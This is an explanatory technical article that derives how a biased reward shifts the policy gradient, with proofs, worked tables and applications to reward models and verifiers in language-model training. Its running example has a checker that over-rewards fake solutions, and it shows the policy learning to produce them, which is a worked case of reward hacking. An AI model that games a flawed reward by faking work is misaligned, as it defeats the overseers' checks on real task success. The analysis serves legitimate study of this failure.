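# How a Biased Reward Shifts the Policy Gradient

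## Rewards, returns and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that directly adjust the probabilities of the program's actions. They estimate how a small change in each adjustable parameter would affect the expected total reward, then move the parameters in the direction that increases it. Robot controllers and game-playing programs can learn this way, and large language models do so in the later stages of their training.

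The reward used in training often differs slightly from the one its designer intended. For example, a designer who wants good summaries may have to train on another model's scores, which may be slightly too high for long summaries. A systematic error like this remains even when averaged over many episodes. It adds a second term to the gradient the designer wanted the policy to follow, and a short calculation gives the exact direction and size of that term. The calculation starts from the policy gradient for an error-free reward.

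### States, actions and returns

At each step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the program takes an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. If the reward is random, $r(s,a)$ is its average.

A policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ to every action $a$ in every state $s$. Its parameters $\theta$ are usually the weights of a neural network. An episode runs from a starting state through $H$ steps, numbered $0$ to $H-1$, where $H$ is the horizon. An episode that stops early can be treated as remaining in a final state, where every reward is zero, for the rest of the $H$ steps.

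The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps into the episode counts as 8.1. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards after this weighting, and the expected return is the average of that sum over all the episodes the policy might produce:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

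When $r$ is the reward the designer intends, $J(\theta)$ is the true return. It depends on $\theta$ because the policy determines how likely each episode is.

Many textbooks use an infinite sum instead, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes both versions. The infinite sum needs $\gamma<1$, and the value of an action then depends only on the state. With a finite horizon, the value also depends on how many steps are left, so a policy that should behave differently near the end needs the step number in its state. But a finite horizon means that every sum below has finitely many terms and $\gamma=1$ is allowed.

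### The gradient of the expected return

Write $\tau$ for an episode, the full list of its states and actions, and $R(\tau)$ for its return. The probability of an episode is a product with one factor for each thing that happens in it:

$$P_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=0}^{H-2}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The expected return is then $J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$, with an integral in place of the sum if states or actions are continuous. Once an episode is given, its return is a fixed number, so $\theta$ enters only through $P_\theta(\tau)$ and

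$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

This expression is correct but hard to use. It is not an average over episodes, so running the policy and averaging does not estimate it. The log-derivative step repairs that. Since the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, it follows that $\nabla P_\theta(\tau)=P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$, and therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\big].$$

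The logarithm also turns the long product into a sum. The starting distribution and the transition probabilities do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and they drop out:

$$\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

We can compute this without knowing how the environment works. The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the score of the action taken at step $t$. It points in the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable in that state.

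As it stands, the formula multiplies every score by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. Those earlier rewards contribute nothing on average, because in any given state the scores average to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla 1=0.$$

A reward from step $t'<t$ does not depend on which action the policy draws at step $t$. Its product with the score at step $t$ therefore has mean zero, and one can strike it out. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, an appendix to the company's introductory course on the subject, gives this proof under the heading "Don't Let the Past Distract You". What remains are the rewards from step $t$ on. Taking a common factor $\gamma^t$ out of them gives the form that the rest of the argument uses:

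$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t\Big],\qquad G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1-t}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}).$$

The discount factor appears twice in the estimator. Inside $G_t$, it weights rewards by their distance from the action, and outside $G_t$, it weights the action by its distance from the start of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes both, but Nota and Thomas (2020) point out in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that many implementations drop the outer one.

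The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, follows from the formula. It runs the current policy for a number of episodes, computes the sum inside the brackets for each, averages the results, and takes a small step in that direction. It then discards the episodes and runs new ones, because the step has changed the policy and the expectation is over episodes from the current policy. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the algorithm and proved that its average update equals the step size times the gradient of the expected reward, provided all parameters share one step size. He first treated tasks with an immediate reward, then episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end. For rewards that arrive during an episode, he remarked that crediting each action only with the rewards that come after it is potentially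 better.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, gave the result its general form and the name "policy gradient theorem". They pointed out that the gradient in the theorem does not include the derivative of how often the program visits each state, which would be very hard to estimate. A change of policy does change which states the program visits, but the later rewards inside $G_t$ account for this effect.

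All of this concerns the average direction of a step. The gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the policy, so following it can lead to a local maximum that is not the best one available. Williams noted that even in a simple choice between two actions, where the average step always moves towards the better one, a version of the algorithm has some chance of converging permanently to the worse one.

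### Baselines

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and two actions. It picks action A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and action B otherwise, and the episode then ends. The score is $1-p$ when it picks A and $-p$ when it picks B. If A earns 11 and B earns 10, the expected return is $11p+10(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\times(11-10)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$.

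REINFORCE's estimate of this gradient is correct on average but far off in any single episode. The estimate is $0.5\times 11=5.5$ after A and $-0.5\times 10=-5$ after B. The two average to the true gradient, 0.25, but each is at least twenty times as large in magnitude. Most of each estimate comes from the 10 points that both actions earn.

The remedy is a baseline: a number subtracted from the return before it multiplies the score. With a baseline of 10.5 the two estimates become $0.5\times 0.5$ and $-0.5\times(-0.5)$, both exactly 0.25. The baseline may be any function $c(s_t)$ of the state, and it leaves the mean of the estimator alone because the scores in a state average to zero:

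$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,c(s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^t\,c(s_t)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big]$$
$$=\mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^t\,c(s_t)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s_t)\Big]=0.$$

The argument fails if the baseline depends on the action whose score it multiplies, because $c$ can no longer be taken out of the sum over actions. Otherwise, the choice of baseline affects only the variance. The average reward is the usual choice, and Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that in long-running tasks it becomes the best constant baseline as the discount factor approaches 1. For a single choice between two actions, they confirmed Peter Dayan's earlier result that the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action. At $p=0.5$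 that is the plain average, which is why 10.5 worked perfectly above.

### Language models as policies

A language model fits this scheme with a horizon of one, where the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as the common convention in work on the later training of language models. The model writes its answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of the answer is the product of the token probabilities, so its score is the sum of the token scores. With one step, the discount factor has no effect, and the estimator reduces to the answer's score multiplied by the quantity its reward minus a baseline. Counting every token as a separate action, with $\gamma=1$ and a single reward at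 the end, gives the same result, because each token's score is multiplied by the same final reward, as in Williams's episodes.

Human annotators cannot mark every answer a model produces during training, so reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model, which is faster. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. To give their preferences, annotators usually compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the numbers so that the difference between them predicts the annotators' choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that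 people prefer the first answer is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's.

Where answers are right or wrong, developers instead use a verifier, a program or model that marks the answer. It may compare a final number with the known solution or, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) mentions, run the model's code. When correct answers can take many forms, as with proofs, the verifier may be another language model prompted with the marking criteria. Hand-written rules often supply part of the reward as well. In mathematics training, for example, the reward is commonly the sum of one term for a correct answer and another for putting it in the required format.

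Ackermann and colleagues call all of these proxy rewards, because each stands in for a true reward that nobody can compute directly. Each can be wrong in different ways. A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons, mostly between answers from an earlier version of the language model, and has to extrapolate to other answers. A model used as a judge may score a wrong answer highly because of its formatting.

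One common safeguard is the KL penalty, which subtracts from the expected reward a coefficient $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)\big]$. This divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference is usually the model as it was at the start of this stage of training, according to *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025). Ackermann and colleagues note that the penalty slows training and that some recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it.

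### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" has unrelated meanings in this literature. In discussions of language model output, it usually means social bias. For example, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, lists perpetuating social biases among the behaviours that violate human preferences, along with producing offensive content and falsehoods. A reward model can favour prejudiced text, but what follows applies equally to an error that favours bullet points.

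Statisticians call an estimator biased when its average over many samples differs from the quantity it should estimate. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the word this way, for gradient estimates that are biased because they ignore the discount factor when weighting states. These estimates can be biased even when the reward is accurate.

Reward bias, the subject here, is a systematic error in the reward itself. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, write it as a function $b(s,a)$ added to the true reward, so that the policy trains on

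$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+b(s,a).$$

The value $b(s,a)$ is the average amount by which the training reward $\tilde r$ is above or below $r$ when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a language model, it is the average error in the reward for a particular answer to a particular prompt. The rest of the error is reward noise, which averages to zero given the state and action. An estimator computed from $\tilde r$ can be a statistically unbiased estimator of the gradient of the expected $\tilde r$-return and still differ from $\nabla J$ on average.

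## Why the shift equals the gradient of the bias's return

Training on $\tilde r$ instead of $r$ changes the average REINFORCE update by a single added term. Let $B(\theta)$ be the bias return, the expected discounted sum of the errors that the policy collects in an episode:

$$B(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,b(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Write $\tilde g$ for the REINFORCE estimate computed from the training rewards and averaged over any number of episodes. Proposition 2 of Timor and colleagues gives its expected value:

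$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g]=\nabla J(\theta)+\nabla B(\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the shifted objective, $J+B$, so on average the policy ascends $J+B$, as it would if $\tilde r$ were the intended reward. Timor and colleagues studied policies trained in a learned simulator with rewards from a learned model, but the result applies to any source of systematic reward error. They write the estimator without the outer factor $\gamma^t$. The identity is exact with that factor, which is included in everything below.

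### A two-step example

Suppose a program starts in state $s_1$, where it can attempt a problem (action $a_1$), which leads to state $s_2$, or skip it (action $a_2$), which ends the episode. Neither action earns a reward. At $s_2$, the program can solve the problem properly ($a_1$), for a true reward of 1, or write something that only looks like a solution ($a_2$), for a true reward of 0. The checker that supplies the training reward is correct except that it gives the fake solution a reward of $w$ instead of 0. So $b(s_2,a_2)=w$, and $b$ is zero everywhere else.

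The policy has two parameters. It chooses $a_1$ at $s_1$ with probability $p=\sigma(\theta_1)$ and $a_1$ at $s_2$ with probability $q=\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Rewards at $s_2$ arrive one step into the episode, so they count $\gamma$ times their face value, and

$$J=\gamma pq,\qquad B=\gamma p(1-q)w.$$

Nota and Thomas devised this problem, without the checker's mistake, to study algorithms that leave out the outer discount factor.

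The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which gives

$$\nabla J=\big(\gamma p(1-p)q,\ \gamma pq(1-q)\big),\qquad \nabla B=\big(\gamma p(1-p)(1-q)w,\ -\gamma pq(1-q)w\big).$$

When $\theta_1=\theta_2=0$, $p=q=0.5$. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $w=0.6$, the gradients are $\nabla J=(0.0625,\,0.0625)$ and $\nabla B=(0.0375,\,-0.0375)$, and the policy follows their sum, $(0.1,\,0.025)$. The mistake strengthens the push towards attempting the problem by 60%, weakens the push towards solving it properly by 60%, and turns the direction of the update by about 31 degrees.

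REINFORCE estimates these derivatives from sampled episodes, which come in three kinds here. At $\theta=0$, the score is 0.5 for $a_1$ and $-0.5$ for $a_2$. In an episode with a fake solution, the training return from the first step is $\gamma w=0.3$, so the estimate for $\theta_1$ is $0.5\times0.3=0.15$. The estimate for $\theta_2$ is the outer discount factor times the score times the reward, or $0.5\times(-0.5)\times0.6=-0.15$. The table shows the contributions of the true reward and the bias separately.

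| Episode | Probability | Estimate from $r$ | Estimate from $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Attempt, solve properly | 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0) |
| Attempt, fake | 0.25 | (0, 0) | (0.15, −0.15) |
| Average | | (0.0625, 0.0625) | (0.0375, −0.0375) |

The averages in the last row match the two gradients.

### Two proofs

The quickest proof uses the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. From any step $t$ on, the training return is the true return plus the errors still to come:

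$$\tilde G_t=G_t+G^b_t,\qquad G^b_t=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1-t}\gamma^k\,b(s_{t+k},a_{t+k}).$$

Putting this into the estimator for one episode and taking the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G^b_t\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, $\nabla J$. The second has the same form with $b$ in place of $r$. The derivation of the policy gradient requires only that $r$ be a fixed function of state and action, and $b$ is one too. So the second term is the gradient of the expected discounted sum of $b$, which is $\nabla B$.

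Timor and colleagues take the same steps in a different order. They treat $\tilde r$ as the correct reward for another decision problem with the same states, actions and dynamics, and apply the policy-gradient formula to that problem once. They then split its expected return into $J+B$ and differentiate. Either way, a baseline cannot cancel $\nabla B$, even if the algorithm computes the baseline from past training rewards.

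The other proof does not mention the estimator's terms at all. It starts by counting how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$d_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the infinite-horizon version of this quantity, which they call the occupancy measure. They note that the expected return is the inner product of these frequencies with the reward: multiply each state–action pair's frequency by its reward and add up the results. For the training reward, this gives

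$$\sum_{s,a}d_\theta(s,a)\,\tilde r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d_\theta(s,a)\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s,a}d_\theta(s,a)\,b(s,a)=J(\theta)+B(\theta).$$

The policy's parameters appear only in the frequencies, so

$$\nabla B(\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\nabla d_\theta(s,a)\;b(s,a).$$

In the example, only the pair $(s_2,a_2)$ has an error. Its frequency is $\gamma p(1-q)=0.125$, and the gradient of that frequency is $(0.0625,\,-0.0625)$. Multiplying this gradient by $w=0.6$ gives $\nabla B$ again.

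This version shows that the shift is linear in the error. Doubling $b$ doubles $\nabla B$, and when a reward has several faults, their shifts add. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) had already used this property. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so the policy gradient is a matrix times the vector of weights. An observer can therefore look for the weights that best explain how a learner's parameters change. If the learner were training on a biased reward, the observer would at best recover the weights of $\tilde r$, because those weights drive the updates.

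### Why the average error is the wrong thing to look at

A reward's average error is $B$, but the update depends on $\nabla B$, which measures how much more error the policy would collect if it changed slightly. A checker that is 0.01 too generous on average is therefore not necessarily safer than one that is 0.5 too generous.

$B$ can be large even when its gradient is zero. Suppose the checker in the example gave 0.6 too much reward for both actions at $s_1$ and made no mistake at $s_2$. Every episode would then contain an error of 0.6, so $B$ would be 0.6, eight times its original value. Yet $\nabla B$ would be zero, because no change in the policy could change this error.

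Now suppose the checker scored the fake 0.6 too high and the proper solution 0.6 too low. When training begins, at $q=0.5$, these errors cancel and the average error $B$ is zero. But $\nabla B=(0,\,-0.075)$, and its $\theta_2$ component has the opposite sign to the true gradient of 0.0625 and a larger magnitude, so the policy would learn to fake solutions.

An error can also affect actions whose own rewards are accurate. In the original example, the checker makes no mistake at $s_1$, but the bias still adds 0.0375 to the gradient for $\theta_1$. Attempting the problem leads to $s_2$, where there is extra reward to collect. To see this in general, let $Q^b(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of errors from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Averaging over everything that happens after each action turns the second term of the first proof into

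$$\nabla B(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,Q^b(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

So the policy moves towards actions with a high $Q^b$, whether the error comes immediately or several steps later. Here $Q^b(s_1,a_1)=\gamma(1-q)w=0.15$, although $b(s_1,a_1)=0$. Someone who checked only the rewards at $s_1$ would find them all correct and could not explain why the program attempts too many problems.

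The shift also changes as the policy changes, even if the checker stays the same. If the program already solves 90% of the problems it attempts properly, with $p$ still at 0.5, $\nabla B$ falls to $(0.0075,\,-0.0135)$ because there are fewer fakes for the checker to over-reward. Measuring the shift early in training therefore does not give its size later.

### What the identity assumes

The episodes have to come from the current policy acting in the real environment. REINFORCE requires episodes from the current policy with any reward, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* notes.

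The requirement that episodes come from the real environment is a substantial restriction in the setting that Timor and colleagues study. Their policies train in a learned simulator, but Proposition 2 assumes episodes that follow the true dynamics, to isolate the effect of the reward. A faulty simulator changes the visit frequencies. Suppose a simulator of the two-step problem wrongly ended one attempt in five before it reached $s_2$. The expected estimate would be $(0.08,\,0.02)$ instead of $(0.1,\,0.025)$, and no term in $\nabla B$ accounts for the difference.

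Errors in predicting next states may be harder to remove than errors in predicting rewards. In an artificial control task, Timor and colleagues trained a separate network for each. According to their fitted curves, ten times as much data cut the reward network's squared error by a factor of about nine, but the next-state network's by only about a fifth. They warn that the exact ratio depends on the architecture and the size of the task, and a next state with twelve components is harder to predict than a single reward. A language model that writes one answer to a prompt avoids next-state errors because it has no next state to simulate.

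Finally, $b$ must not depend on $\theta$. If it does, the gradient of $B$ gains the extra term $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla b]$, which REINFORCE leaves out. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives the corresponding correction for any reward that depends on the parameters. The bias can depend on $\theta$ when a model grades its own answers, a setup that *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines. A separate reward model that developers retrain occasionally is less of a problem. Its errors stay fixed during each update, so the identity holds for that update, but each retraining changes the shifted objective.

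### Random errors and errors that depend on the whole episode

So far $b$ has been a fixed number for each state and action. Real checkers may give different marks to the same answer, and they may judge an early step based on what came later. The identity still holds in both cases, as long as the estimator multiplies every score by the return of the whole episode.

Let $e$ be the total error in an episode's return, discounted in the usual way, and let $b(\tau)=\mathbb{E}[e\mid\tau]$ be its average given everything that happened in episode $\tau$. Then

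$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\,(R(\tau)+e)\big]=\nabla J(\theta)+\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\,b(\tau)=\nabla J(\theta)+\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[b(\tau)].$$

The first step holds the episode fixed and averages over the randomness in $e$. The second step is the log-derivative step in reverse. The derivation does not require $b(\tau)$ to be a sum of separate errors for each step of the episode.

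So only the error's average given the episode affects the expected gradient. A checker that gives every fake solution 0.6 has the same $b$ as one that gives 60% of fakes full marks and the rest nothing. The policies they train follow the same path on average, though the second checker's gradient estimates vary more. Timor and colleagues also condition on the episode to prove that zero-mean reward noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Their theorem assumes that the noise is independent from step to step and has the same finite variance at each, but only their bound on the estimator's variance needs those assumptions. The expected gradient stays the same as long as the noise averages zero given the episode. An error that averages zero only over all episodes together can still shift it, as happened with the checker that scored fakes too high and proper solutions too low.

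REINFORCE can learn from a reward for the whole episode in practice as well as in theory. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) tested it on a grid of 10 by 15 squares with episodes of 30 steps. Each episode had one reward, which was 1 if the program spent the last three steps at or next to a goal and 0 otherwise, so no single state and action determined it. The program learned a good policy using 30 sampled episodes to estimate each gradient.

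The problem arises when an algorithm multiplies each score only by the rewards that come after it. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, shows that dropping the earlier rewards is safe because they are already fixed when the policy draws its action. *Convergence Proof for Actor-Critic Methods Applied to PPO and RUDDER* (2020) explicitly states the assumption this requires, which is that a reward may depend on the past but not on the future.

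A checker that reads the finished episode before it marks the first step can break this assumption. Suppose our checker, when fooled by a fake solution, adds the error to the reward for the attempt at $s_1$ instead of the reward at $s_2$. The error is now $\gamma w=0.3$, so that every episode has the same return as before. $\nabla B$ is therefore still $(0.0375,\,-0.0375)$, and an estimator that uses whole-episode returns still recovers it. But an estimator that drops earlier rewards never multiplies the score at $s_2$ by the error, so its expected value is $(0.1,\,0.0625)$ instead of $(0.1,\,0.025)$.

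With this omission, the update is no longer the gradient of $J+B$ or of any other objective, even though its $\theta_2$ component equals the true gradient and so looks like an improvement. In a gradient, the derivative of the first component with respect to $\theta_2$ equals the derivative of the second with respect to $\theta_1$. Here the bias contributes $-\gamma p(1-p)q(1-q)w$ to the first of these derivatives and nothing to the second.

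*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general rule that covers this case. Each random choice's score must multiply every cost (here, every reward) that the choice influences, wherever it falls in the episode. In most problems an action influences only the rewards that follow it, so the usual shortcut of dropping earlier rewards is correct. If a later action can change an earlier reward, that reward must stay in the later action's term.

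*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from language-model training. It rewards individual steps of a solution because a single reward for the whole solution encourages wrong steps when the final answer is correct and discourages right steps when it is incorrect. In 1,000 sampled solutions to mathematics problems, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with a correct final answer were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with an incorrect answer were right. A language model acting as judge receives the complete solution and a list of criteria, and ties each criterion to a step. The resulting rewards are normalised across several solutions to the same problem and go only to the tokens of the step concerned.

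The judge sees the whole solution, so its verdict on the first step may depend on the last. For example, it might flag a mistake that it would have missed without a later correction. Xie and colleagues argue in an appendix that their estimator is unbiased, since the judge scores finished answers and a suitable baseline does not depend on the action. That argument justifies subtracting the baseline, but not pairing each token with its own step's reward alone, which ignores the token's influence on the verdicts for other steps. So the identity does not describe this method exactly. The method still worked well. On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 3.57 points more than with rewards from the same kind of criteria for whole answers.

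### The one-step case: a covariance

When a language model answers a single prompt, the episode has one step and these complications disappear. Write $y$ for the answer and leave the prompt fixed. Then $\nabla B=\mathbb{E}[b(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, and because the score has mean zero, this is a covariance:

$$\nabla B(\theta)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(b(y),\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big).$$

Each parameter has its own covariance between its score and the reward error. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. If increasing a parameter makes long answers more likely, its score tends to be positive for those answers. The score then covaries positively with the error, and the bias shifts that parameter's gradient upward. The bias does not shift the gradient for a parameter whose score is uncorrelated with the error. With many prompts, the total shift is the average of the per-prompt covariances.

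*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats the whole policy gradient for a fixed prompt as the covariance of the score with the reward. Subtracting the mean from either variable leaves the covariance unchanged, which gives two unbiased estimators. Group-based methods such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which sample several answers to the same prompt, centre the rewards. Score centering instead centres the scores. The choice affects the variance, but both methods estimate the covariance of the score with $\tilde r$, so both include the score's covariance with $b$.

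The formula becomes more concrete if each possible answer has its own adjustable number $z_y$, called a logit, and the policy is a softmax: the probability $\pi(y)$ is $e^{z_y}$ divided by the sum of such terms over all answers. Raising $z_y$ makes $y$ more likely and every other answer less likely. The derivative of $\log\pi(y')$ with respect to $z_y$ is $1-\pi(y)$ if $y'$ is the same answer and $-\pi(y)$ if it is not. Averaging $b(y')$ times this derivative over the answers gives

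$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial z_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(b(y)-\bar b\big),\qquad \bar b=\sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,b(y').$$

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves the same formula for the full reward. In that version, the bracket contains the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reward model gives 0.2 too much reward for length. The average error is 0.1.

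| Answer | Probability | $r$ | $b$ | Change in logit from $r$ | Change in logit from $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Long, correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Long, wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

The reward for the short answer is exactly right, but the answer's logit rises only half as fast as it should because the error in its reward, zero, is below average. The logit of the long correct answer now rises faster than that of the short one, when it should rise more slowly.

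Because of the factor $\pi(y)$, an answer that the reward model greatly overrates has almost no effect on the average update while the policy hardly ever produces it. The push towards the answer grows as its probability grows, at least until it is common enough to raise $\bar b$ noticeably. A real language model uses the same weights to produce every answer, rather than a separate logit for each, so a change that favours one overrated answer can also make similar answers more likely. The covariance formula allows for this because it holds for any choice of parameters.

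When episodes have several steps and each state has its own logits, $Q^b$ replaces $b$ in the formula, and the result is multiplied by the discounted frequency of visits to the state. In the two-step example, every episode visits $s_1$, where the average of $Q^b$ over the two actions is 0.075, so the shift in $\theta_1$ is $0.5\times(0.15-0.075)=0.0375$. The discounted frequency of visits to $s_2$ is $\gamma p=0.25$, and the average error there is 0.3, so the shift in $\theta_2$ is $0.25\times0.5\times(0-0.3)=-0.0375$.

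## Why more samples remove noise but not bias

The identity describes the expected update. An actual update averages $K$ episodes, so it also differs from the true gradient by a random error. Reward noise increases this error, but the error shrinks as $K$ grows. The shift from reward bias does not depend on $K$.

### What noise costs

Theorem 2 of Timor and colleagues deals with noise. Suppose the checker adds an independent random error to the reward at every step, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\eta^2$. The expected estimate is still $\nabla J$, as the previous section showed, and the variance of the estimate $\hat g$ satisfies

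$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]\le\mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}}+\frac{\sigma_\eta^2\,H\,W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The variance of the vector $\hat g$ here means the sum of the variances of its components. $H$ is the horizon. $W^2$ is the squared length of the longest score in each episode, averaged over episodes. $W^2$ measures how far an error in one reward can move the parameters.

We prove the bound by first holding an episode fixed. The error in the reward at step $t$ multiplies the sum of the discounted scores of all actions up to $t$, so the noise contributes $H$ terms, each a random number times a fixed vector. The random numbers are independent, so the variances of the terms add. Each vector is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as long as the longest score, because $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$. One episode's noise therefore has variance of at most $\sigma_\eta^2HW^2/(1-\gamma)^2$,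 and averaging $K$ independent episodes divides this by $K$. The bound still holds with the outer discount factor, which only shortens the vectors.

The bound can be loose. In the two-step example, every score has length 0.5, so $W^2=0.25$. If noise of variance 0.36 affects both steps, the upper bound on the variance it adds to one episode's estimate is 0.72, but the actual increase is about 0.12. When a language model writes one answer to a prompt, the noise adds exactly $\sigma_\eta^2$ times the mean squared length of the score, divided by $K$.

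### What bias costs

With a biased reward, the estimate's distance from the true gradient has two parts:

$$\tilde g-\nabla J=\big(\tilde g-\mathbb{E}[\tilde g]\big)+\nabla B.$$

The bracket averages to zero and $\nabla B$ is a fixed vector, so the cross term disappears when we square the length of both sides and take the average. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde g-\nabla J\|^2\big]=\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]+\|\nabla B\|^2,$$

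where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from a single episode.

In the two-step example with $w=0.6$, the squared length of one episode's estimate averages 0.0425. Subtracting the squared length of the mean, 0.010625, gives a variance of 0.031875. The squared bias is $2\times0.0375^2=0.0028125$. A second checker that gives a fake solution either 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability makes errors as large as the first checker's, but its errors average to zero.

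| Episodes | Mean squared error, random ±0.6 | Mean squared error, always +0.6 | Share due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0347 | 0.0347 | 8% |
| 12 | 0.0029 | 0.0055 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0031 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0028 | 99% |

With one episode, the two checkers are equally bad. From 12 episodes on, bias makes up most of the first checker's error, and even unlimited further episodes could only about halve that error. The typical distance from the true gradient never falls below 0.053, or 60% of the true gradient's length.

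Bias also accumulates faster than noise over a training run. Random errors in successive updates point in different directions and partly cancel, so over 100 small updates they add up to only about ten times the error in one. The bias points in nearly the same direction each time, at least until the policy has changed noticeably, so it adds up to about 100 times the bias in one update.

### Many cheap labels or few good ones

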